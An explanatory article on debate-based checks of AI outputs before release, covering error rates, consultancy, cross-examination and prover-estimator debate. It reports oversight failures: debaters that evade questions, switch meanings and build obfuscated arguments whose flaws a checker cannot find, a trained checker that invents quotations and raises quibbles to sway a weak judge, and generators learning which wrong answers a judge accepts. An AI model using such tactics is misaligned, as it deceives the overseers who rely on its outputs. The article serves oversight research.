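# Debate-based checking of AI outputs before release, and how far repeating the check helps

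## Release checks, their two kinds of error, and what a debate adds

A release check is a review of an AI model's output before anyone relies on it. In a debate-based check, a second model argues that the output is false or fails to answer the question, and a judge decides whether that objection stands. The approach grew out of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human.

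The generator is the model that writes the output, and the checker is the model that argues against it. In simpler designs, the checker only votes. The judge is the person or weaker model that reads the arguments and gives the verdict. Papers use many other names for these roles, such as proposer and critic, prover and verifier, or Alice and Bob. A check is one complete review of an output, ending in accept or reject.

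### The path of one output

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the example of a model asked for a conference schedule without clashes. The schedule puts a speaker called Lee in a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. In the paper, a person questions the generator directly. In a debate-based check, a second model, the checker, would look for the clash and point to the two entries, and the judge would only have to compare their times. The judge would uphold the objection, and the check would reject the schedule. If the checker had found nothing, or the judge had dismissed its objection, the schedule would have gone to the user.

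After a rejection, the system can withhold the output or ask the generator for another. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a working loop that retries rejected proofs in research mathematics. Prover agents write a complete proof. Separate verifier agents, which see the problem and the finished proof but none of the prover's intermediate work, report on its errors, and a verdict agent then returns either DONE or CONTINUE. After CONTINUE, the prover receives the failed proof and the reports and tries again. In Microsoft's commercial Researcher agent in Copilot, GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it before delivery, but Claude's role is to improve the draft, not to decide whether the user should see it.

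### Judging an answer one could not have produced

A judge who could do the task alone could easily check the output by redoing the task and comparing the results. Irving and colleagues describe tasks that are progressively harder to check. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Other answers are harder still to judge because their flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, even with an explanation attached. A model that points out a flaw may also be wrong, so its criticism needs criticism too.

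Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, and it covers methods for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as giving accurate feedback to AI systems in training despite human judges' limited skill and time. Debate is one of several proposed solutions.

An objection should help because a specific complaint is often much easier to assess than a whole answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, compare confirming that a 50-page proof is valid with checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before. Many people who could never check the whole proof could check the step. A judge can likewise verify a counterexample or a failing test case from a small excerpt. If the judge correctly upholds an objection,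 the answer is wrong, but an answer that survives every objection may still be wrong, since only this checker and this judge have tested it, in the time they had. Marro and colleagues also concede that some domains, including subjective evaluation, lack the short certificates of error on which the method depends.

A generator can avoid every false statement by saying almost nothing, so a check also has to consider informativeness, meaning how well the output answers the question. Marro and colleagues allow complaints of "obscurity" as well as incorrectness. An answer is obscure if it skips steps or leaves terms undefined, so that nobody can verify it in reasonable time. This covers some uninformative answers, but not evasive replies that are clearly written.

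### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can pass a bad output, which is a false acceptance, or fail a good one, which is a false rejection. The share of generated outputs that are bad is b. The chance that one check passes a good output is a_g, and the chance that it passes a bad output is a_b. The false rejection rate is 1 − a_g, and the false acceptance rate is a_b.

Complexity theorists have studied a similar pair of errors since the 1980s. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) considered a verifier with limited computing time who exchanges messages with a prover whose computing power is unlimited. They required the verifier to almost always accept a true statement from a prover who follows the rules, a requirement now called completeness. They also required that no prover, even one who breaks the rules, have more than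 a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted, which is now called soundness. High completeness corresponds to few false rejections, and good soundness to few false acceptances.

The correspondence between soundness and a_b is loose in one important respect. Soundness is a guarantee against every possible strategy of the prover, whereas a_b, as measured in practice, is an average over the bad outputs of one particular generator. Zhang and colleagues show what the stronger guarantee takes, using a check that lists all J requirements a clash-free schedule must meet, draws one at random, and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has any clash, a correctly executed check of this kind rejects it with probability at least 1/J, however the generator replies. With 50 requirements the check is weak, since a schedule with a single clash would pass 98% of the time, but 98% is the maximum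 for any generator. A language model that wrongly accepts 20% of bad outputs in a test looks far better but has no guaranteed maximum, because another generator, or the same one after more training, might produce errors that this judge always misses.

Debate has its own version of the two conditions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define them using two numbers, c above one half and s below it. If the claim is true, an honest debater arguing for it must win with probability at least c against any opponent. If the claim is false and the opposing debater plays the honest strategy, the verifier must accept the claim with probability at most s, whatever its defender does. This soundness guarantee therefore doesn't cover debates in which the opposing debater is too weak to find the flaw or unwilling to point it out.

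### A single check in numbers

Take a generator that produces bad outputs 10% of the time (b = 0.10) and a check that passes 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones (a_g = 0.95, a_b = 0.20). Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad outputs | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All outputs | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 outputs that the system releases, 20 are bad, which is about 2.3%. The check has cut the bad share from 10% to less than a quarter of that, at the price of losing 5% of the good outputs. More than a third of everything it rejects (45 of 125) was fine. In general the bad share among released outputs is

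b × a_b / (b × a_b + (1 − b) × a_g).

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is good are 9 to 1. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the rule that an acceptance multiplies these odds by a_g/a_b. With a multiplier of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, the odds become 42.75 to 1. The generator's quality sets the starting odds, and the check's quality separately sets the multiplier. With the same check and a generator that is wrong half the time, about 17% of released outputs would be bad.

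The 2.3% and the 20% are easy to confuse, and published figures do not always make clear which one they report. In the trial by An and colleagues, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17. The denominator is the number of accepted proofs, so the figure estimates the bad share among released outputs and not a_b, whose denominator would be the number of bad proofs. Both are zero when nothing bad is accepted, but otherwise they can differ widely, as in the example. Seventeen is also a small sample. If 16% of accepted proofs were bad, 17 accepted proofs would still all be good about one time in twenty. a_g remains unknown because the count does not include how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

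If the generator retries the questions behind the 125 rejected outputs under the same conditions, the share of questions with an accepted answer rises from 87.5% after one attempt to 98.4% after two and 99.8% after three. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the average number of attempts per accepted output, which is one divided by the acceptance rate, or about 1.14 here. However, the share of bad outputs among those accepted stays at 2.3%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that, with a fixed check and independent attempts, this share is the same whatever the limit on attempts.

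That result holds for one question at a time, but the generator's error rate varies between questions. In the extreme case, it always answers 90% of questions correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong. With a single check, 2.3% of released answers are still bad. But a system that regenerates until something passes will eventually release an answer to every question, including those it always gets wrong, so 10% of its released answers will be bad and the check will only have added delay. Real generators fall somewhere between the two cases, so a limit on attempts protects users as well as saving money, provided that the system withholds an answer at the limit instead of releasing the last failed attempt.

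### What the objection changes

A judge could also read the output alone, or hear only the generator's argument for it. The second arrangement is called consultancy, and experimenters use it as a baseline for debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared consultancy with debate on programming problems and abstract puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger arguing model and a weaker judge. For three of the five pairs, adding a checker lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate about the same. Consultancy had made judges more likely to agree with the generator, whether it was right or wrong. The checker gave them something specific to verify, such as an input on which the program would fail.

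If an improvement of that size lowered a_b in the example from 0.20 to 0.12 and nothing else changed, the bad share among released outputs would drop from 2.3% to 1.4%. Debate made no difference on the other two pairs. In those pairs, the checker was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a checker that is no better than the judge at this seems unlikely to help.

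A persuasive checker can also cause a release check to reject good outputs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic without limiting the length of its critiques. Its objections grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored verbose arguments. A release check built on that critic would reject nearly everything. The researchers restored balance to the debate with word limits of up to 150 words.

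### Two meanings of "round"

An exchange is one argument and its reply within a debate. Repeating a check means running all of it again on the same output, with a new debate and a new verdict. More exchanges give the judge more to read before making one decision. Repeating the check produces several decisions, so someone has to choose a rule for combining them.

Papers call both of these "rounds", sometimes within the same text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate as k rounds in which the two sides send messages. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also uses a fixed number of rounds per debate, with three turns for each debater. In *QED*, a round is a full cycle of writing and verifying a proof, usually a new one, so it is neither an exchange nor a repeated check. *AI safety via debate* includes a "two round debate" but also uses "a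 single round of the debate game" to mean an entire debate. Elasky and colleagues have speech rounds inside a debate but compute their statistics over rounds that are whole debates.

Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times on each transcript and averaged the votes, which only partly repeats the check. Averaging reduces the effect of the judge's randomness, but unlike a full repeat, it doesn't give the checker a second chance to find a flaw it overlooked.

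### Training rewards and release decisions

Most research on debate has been about training. Two models argue, a judge picks a winner, and the verdict is used as a reward to train the models, in the hope that honesty will be the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues write that at test time the agents can just state their answers without debating. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training while the system is in use to keep the error rate below a bound, but only in settings where a few errors do little damage. A release check, by contrast, has to decide about a particular output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues come closest to this. They would still run the debate when the model is in use, without human feedback, and trust the generator's output unless the other model points out a flaw.

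Training and release place different demands on the judge. A training reward can be a fraction, such as the 0.75 that the generator received for six of eight favourable votes in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, but a release decision must be yes or no. A false rejection in training withholds a reward that was due, while at release it deprives the user of a good answer or requires the operator to make another attempt. A false acceptance at release gives someone one bad output, while in training it rewards the generator for the mistake and makes similar mistakes more likely.

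Many of the experiments involve no training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had fixed models debate and measured how often the judge was right, as a proxy for how good a training signal the verdicts would make. Elasky and colleagues did the same with their reward labels. These experiments are useful for release decisions because a release check also has a fixed generator and a fixed judge. The work of Elasky and colleagues is the closest match, since the judge rules on an answer that the generator gave. In the main debates of the 2024 study, the judge instead chose between two answers, one of which was always correct, and each debater defended the answer it was assigned.

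In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a generator trained on mathematics against a lone judge earned steadily higher rewards, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined because it was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. This gain is in the trained generator's accuracy, so it is only weak evidence of what a check would catch at release. The decline under the lone judge is more relevant. An operator who measures a_b once and then trains the generator on the check's verdicts can expect false acceptances to become more common than the measurement indicated.

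## How a checker and a judge argue over one output

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the transcript and picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. That agent wins and the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure after any of these statements and still be wrong, so the debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. An agent that abandons its argument loses, so Alice can't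 win by switching to Hawaii halfway through.

A lie in this game gives the opponent a way to win if the opponent can expose it. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, but if it is false, the same incentive produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

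### The rules, step by step

A release check needs an asymmetric form of debate, because there is only one output to argue about. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted on whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's score was the share of votes in its favour, and the checker's score was the remaining share. The models are not rewarded for winning a particular debate at release, but the scores still matter because they have shaped how the models learned to argue.

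Both models see the question and the finished output, but neither sees the other's private reasoning. Irving and colleagues also considered giving each agent access to the other's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

The judge may see much less than the models do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes debates between people about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. A statement could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. One exchange could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The software highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew that they were verbatim, but everything else in a statement might be a lie. For other tasks, the talk *Adversarial Scalable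 Oversight for Truthfulness* suggests using links to scientific papers, or code that the judge can run, as evidence.

Speaking last can be an advantage, since nobody can answer the final statement. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. The judge saw neither side's latest statement until both had been submitted, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were. In a release check, the generator moves first by producing the output, so the designer only has to decide who speaks last.

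Many automated debates run for a fixed number of exchanges, but Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. After each exchange, the judge stated a probability for each answer and then either stopped or continued. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for length, a judge who stops at 90% scores −0.15 if that answer is right and −3.32 if it is wrong. Moving from 50% to a well-founded 90% raises the average score from −1 to −0.47, enough to outweigh the penalty for ten more exchanges. Even so, in a third of their mistakes the judges had stopped too early, either after a single exchange or just after changing their minds, before anyone could respond to their new reasoning.

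Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their side, with no penalty for length. A penalty would have encouraged debaters who expected to lose to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

A release check has to turn the judge's probability into a yes or no, so it matters whether the judge is rating the arguments or the output. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the judge may stay at 50–50 even when one debater has clearly argued better, if that debater hasn't made a complete case. A release check can apply the same principle by accepting an output only when the judge's probability that it is acceptable is above, say, 90%. A doubtful output then isn't released just because the checker argued badly against it.

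### True answers that tell the reader nothing

The judge in the 2018 game looks for information that is both true and useful, and a release check needs both conditions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. It therefore scores informativeness separately, based on whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

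The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A perfect check for truth alone would have released all the true answers, nearly two thirds of which were uninformative. A human participant's answers were true 94% of the time and both true and informative 87% of the time. Changing the prompt considerably changed how often GPT-3's answers were true, but not how often they were both true and informative, so the prompts that made it more truthful mainly added non-answers.

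Larger models in the study were more informative but generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. These models are long out of date, but adding detail still increases the risk of error. If each claim in an output has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an output with ten claims has only an 82% chance of being entirely true. Checking only for falsehoods therefore favours shorter outputs, even when the reader needs all ten claims.

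Sometimes nobody can tell what the right answer is. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward an agent for admitting ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise "I don't know" would win every debate. They concede that this balance can only partly be measured. An operator would notice a model that always answers "I don't know", but could easily miss a confident answer where the model should have admitted ignorance.

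### One output, two objections

Suppose a tenant uploads a 40-page lease that began on 1 June. She writes that she has a new job in another city and asks whether she can leave at the end of March and what it would cost. The generator answers that clause 14 lets her leave then with two months' written notice, and that a fee may apply.

The checker first argues that the output is false. It quotes the opening of clause 14, which lets tenants leave early only after twelve months, and points out that March is only the tenth month. The generator replies by quoting the next paragraph of the clause, which waives the twelve months for tenants who move for work, and the tenant's message about her job. The judge can dismiss the objection using two short quotations and one sentence from the tenant, without reading the rest of the lease.

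The checker's other objection is that the tenant asked what leaving would cost and the output doesn't tell her. The checker quotes clause 15, which sets the fee at one month's rent. The generator replies that "may apply" is accurate, because the landlord waives the fee on finding a new tenant before she leaves. The judge upholds the objection, and the check rejects the output. The output contains nothing false, but it leaves half of the question unanswered, and the generator's reply shows that it could have answered that half.

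A better answer would be that she'd owe one month's rent, or nothing if the landlord finds a new tenant in time. It would also give the checker two more claims to challenge. If the lease had contained no clause about fees, "the lease does not state a fee" would have been a complete answer, and the checker's second objection should have failed.

### Consultancy and the unanswered critique

In consultancy, the judge in the lease example would have heard only from the generator and would have had to notice the missing fee without help. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, this is common once AI systems are in use, because the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

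Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline meant to represent the worst case of training on human approval, in which a model learns to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is. They had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time and doubled the length limits so that the judge read as much per exchange as in a debate. In about half of the judges' errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Judges can try to prevent this by asking about everything the consultant might have left out, but doing so takes a lot of work.

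Assigning the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy look worse than it would be with a generator that is usually right. Kenton and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by testing open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose. Judges did slightly better in open consultancy than in debate when the model had chosen correctly, but much worse when it had chosen wrongly. For a release check, debate therefore lowers a_g a little and a_b a lot, which is worthwhile wherever releasing a bad output does more harm than losing a good one.

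The gap may widen as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, while training consultants to persuade did not.

A simpler design has the checker write one critique and gives the generator no reply. In the lease example, the judge would have read that March is the tenth month and upheld a mistaken objection, unless it looked up the rest of clause 14. In practice, the reply often adds little. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and measured no change in the judges' performance. But their judges could see the whole problem, and their critic was free to agree with the answer, so there may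 have been few bad objections to rebut.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from a reply with their standard judge. But when they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, debates with a reply kept the verdicts reliable for longer than debates without one. An operator whose judge can look things up can probably skip the reply, but a weak judge facing a combative checker needs it.

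### Evasion, and two attempts to stop it

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates the team ran between people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-text debates missed this target, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

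The dishonest debaters evaded questions. One of them, asked whether a result would still hold if the ice had frozen unevenly, pretended not to understand and then asked a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters could also control the debate by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. Each of their claims might be true within that framework even though the conclusion was false, and the honest debater spent the debate attacking their opponent's account instead of giving their own.

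As a first fix, the team replaced free text with structured claims. Both debaters simultaneously present an argument of two to four short claims, then list objections to each other's arguments. A debater must concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the sole subject of the next exchange, and this repeats until nothing is disputed or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge rules only on the last, narrow dispute, deciding whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached, and that verdict settles the whole debate.

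This makes it harder to change the subject, but makes another problem worse. A short claim without its context is often ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning suits the current exchange. In the team's example, a debater wrongly claims that there are five primes up to 10. The debater splits the count at 5 and asserts that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, that is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice in the total. If it excludes 5, the only such prime is 7. The debater can switch meanings depending on whether the opponent attacks the total or the count between 5 and 10.

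The team addressed this with cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient, and show the judge the reply. A lying opponent must either commit to one meaning, which leaves one half of its argument false, or give inconsistent answers that the debater can quote. People can only approximate this, for example by replaying part of the debate in good faith, but an operator can easily rerun a model from a saved transcript. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

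Cross-examination has several weaknesses. A debater can still give noncommittal answers, and Barnes and colleagues could only hope that the judge would see them as evasive. Their rules also let the questioner ask the same thing about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest generator slips in 5% of its answers, and the slips are independent, it has a 40% chance of giving at least one answer that appears to contradict the others. Cross-examination also doesn't help when an argument is so large that the honest debater knows it is flawed but can't find the flaw.

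The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so anything both debaters accepted would count as true. This instruction also creates a risk in a release check, because the generator and the checker may share a mistake, which the judge would then accept.

### A checker that gains only by objecting

If 90% of a generator's outputs are good, a checker that is scored for rejections and honestly concedes when an output is good will lose nine debates in ten. It could win more often by finding fault with good outputs. Irving and colleagues make this easier by letting a debater win by showing a single flaw in the opponent's argument, even if the other arguments stand. This rule keeps debates short, because nobody has to answer every point, but it also rewards the search for tiny flaws. They note a difficulty with arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence.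 They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if that confidence is overstated.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a checker whose default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the outcome. The checker often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a checker prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. It sometimes objected to steps that the generator had in fact skipped, but it also raised quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few, and each vote earned the checker part of the reward.

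With the weakened judge, the checker made up quotations from the generator's solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. This easily swayed the judge. Software that certifies quotations, as in the debates about stories, would catch the invented ones but not quibbles, which can be accurate but irrelevant. Word limits curb volume, but Kenton and colleagues warn that the limits also keep a checker from explaining a subtle error properly.

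Another option is to reward the checker for a correct verdict instead of a rejection. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed generator and an answer key. The checker learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that directly, but it was slow to learn to lead the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. Their setup also relied on an answer key, which a release check usually lacks. In early trials that allowed draws, debate did no better than a judge alone.

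*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the theory of debate, proposes a non-zero-sum scoring system that makes conceding attractive. The judge rules after every statement. A debater who convincingly defeats the previous argument gains 1 point, the debater whose argument was defeated loses 2, and a debater who concedes loses nothing further. In the essay's example, one AI advises someone to spend a spare $100 on a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, at which point the second does best to concede.

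The penalty has to be larger than the gain because the debate may stop at any moment. Suppose that it stops after each statement with probability p, and that the opponent always exposes a false argument if the debate continues. A debater who convinces the judge with a false argument gains 1 point and then, with probability 1 − p, incurs the penalty. If the penalty is 1 point, the debater averages p points, which is better than the 0 for conceding. If it is 2 points, the average is 2p − 1, which is worse than conceding when p is below 0.5. With p = 0.1, lying earns 0.1 points on average under the smaller penalty and loses 0.8 under the larger one.

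The same penalty can silence an honest checker. If a dishonest generator can persuade the judge to reject a true objection more than half the time, the checker does better by saying nothing. The essay quotes a related warning from the researcher Vojtech Kovarik about scoring rules that penalise both sides when a debate is inconclusive. A debater who points out a fatal flaw that is hard to explain might gain a 5% better chance of winning but also run a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if confusion counts as a draw, but not if it counts as a loss for both sides. Irving and colleagues had already objected in 2018 to rewarding both agents for seeming honest, because the two could collude on consistent lies.

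*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a non-zero-sum score, but its author later conceded, after a discussion in the comments, that the essay gives little reason to prefer it to a zero-sum one. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under either scoring rule. The proposed score also makes a concession hard to interpret, because a checker might concede at once either because it is honest and the output is good or because it has learned not to risk the penalty. An operator could tell these checkers apart by occasionally submitting outputs with known errors and counting how many the checker contests.

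## What longer debates can guarantee in theory

An added exchange helps when it narrows the disagreement, as the quotations from clause 14 did in the lease example, and the debate can stop once the judge can settle what remains. Irving and colleagues argue that this can work even when the full case for an answer is too long for anyone to read. They picture that case as a tree containing every point, counterpoint and reply. A debate follows only one branch, but if strong opponents chose the branch, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur Go player who can't evaluate professional moves can still guess which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game.

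### Halving a disagreement

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, the generator, claims there are 19 primes below 64. There are 18, and Bob, the checker, knows it. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test 64 numbers. The rules require Alice to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The judge confirms that the two counts add up to her total, Bob names the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half again.

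| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 18 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 7 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 51 |

After six exchanges, Alice has to defend the claim that 51 is prime, which the judge disproves by dividing it by 3. Alice could have put the false count in a different half, but two true counts can't add up to a false total, so each time she splits a false total, at least one of the two new counts is false. If she had claimed the true total, 18, and kept giving true counts, Bob could only have challenged true counts and would have lost wherever the debate ended.

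Each exchange halves the range, so a million numbers take 20 exchanges, and 2²⁰⁰ numbers take 200, even though no computer could check that many one by one. Stopping early loses most of the benefit. If a debate over a million numbers stopped after two exchanges, the judge would still have a quarter of a million to test.

The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the results at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep splitting that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this version requires a deterministic simulation. They also think it can handle most arguments that seem to require following every step in order, if the debater states the conclusion of the first half and the debate then continues on one of the halves.

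### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They assume that this judge applies its rule without error, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. They ask which questions such a judge can decide correctly as the debate gets longer.

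With no debate, the judge can decide only the problems it can solve alone, a class called P. If Alice makes one statement, the judge can also decide questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check once someone supplies the evidence, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. The class of such questions is called NP, and it is the limit for a judge who examines an answer without hearing from an opponent.

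If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if she can make a statement that no reply can refute. The judge can then settle questions of the form "is there a destination that no other destination beats?", even though it could never list all the destinations itself. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. Any fixed number of statements corresponds to one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

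Debate can handle the largest class of problems when the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power of that length. Under the assumptions above, every problem in this class, called PSPACE, has a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a program can check the numbers one at a time and remember only the running total. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is also in PSPACE.

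Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The result depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited computing power. In a debate over 2²⁰⁰ numbers, the judge needs only 200 additions and one test, but the debaters have to know the counts, which would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. An honest checker without that much computing power could lose to a generator that makes its numbers up.

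### Bringing down the cost of honesty

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate to remove this assumption. It is called doubly-efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. Their 2024 result requires a step-by-step procedure for answering the question that is short enough for the honest debater to carry out in full. Some steps may involve asking people for their judgment, and their answers may vary.

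The procedure must also not be too sensitive to those answers. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final output shifts by at most Kδ, where K measures the procedure's sensitivity.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the protocol in detail. Alice goes through the procedure one bit at a time, stating the probability that the next bit is 1. The debaters turn this probability into a bit by combining random numbers obtained from copies of each other, so that neither can control the result. At any step, Bob can stop the debate and dispute the stated probability. The judge then samples only that step and rules for Bob if the average differs from Alice's figure by at least about 1/(600K). If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

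Under these conditions, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins with probability at least two thirds, and both debaters need only polynomial time. The number of human judgments depends on K and not on the length of the procedure, so for a fixed K, a procedure with a billion steps needs the same number of judgments as one with a thousand.

A constant number of samples can still be large. With K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600, and the formula in the proof gives about 20 million samples if its logarithm is natural. A tighter analysis might lower this number. A single judgment is enough when people would always give the same answer to a question.

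The honest side still has to carry out the whole procedure, which is a problem when arguments branch. If every claim rests on 99 others, the third level has 970,299 claims and the fourth about 96 million. The debaters have to work through all of them, even though a person judges only one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider this much work infeasible in most cases.

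### Flaws that neither side can locate

Alice could shorten the debate by breaking the claim down only where Bob challenges it, as in the prime example. This depends on Bob knowing which part to challenge. In 2020, Beth Barnes, who had led the debates about physics puzzles at OpenAI, described how a dishonest debater could exploit that dependence with an obfuscated argument. Such an argument takes little effort to produce but contains a flaw that the opponent can't find with any reasonable amount of effort.

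Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,024 steps for a false conclusion. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because he solved the problem another way, but every step looks plausible to him. Alice may not know which step is wrong either, in which case cross-examining her won't expose it. If exactly one step is false and Bob has to guess which half contains it at each of ten halvings, he reaches it in one of 1,024 debates on average. In the other 1,023, the judge sees a true step and correctly upholds it, so Alice wins even though her conclusion is false.

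Adding exchanges doesn't solve this problem. Each exchange makes the final claim easier to judge but requires another guess from Bob. The rules also can't let Bob win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere, since he could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. Irving and colleagues avoided the difficulty in 2018 only because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step.

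Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the next exchange is about that sub-claim. If neither of them can tell which sub-claims are more likely to be false, Bob can spread his doubt over all of them, and Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

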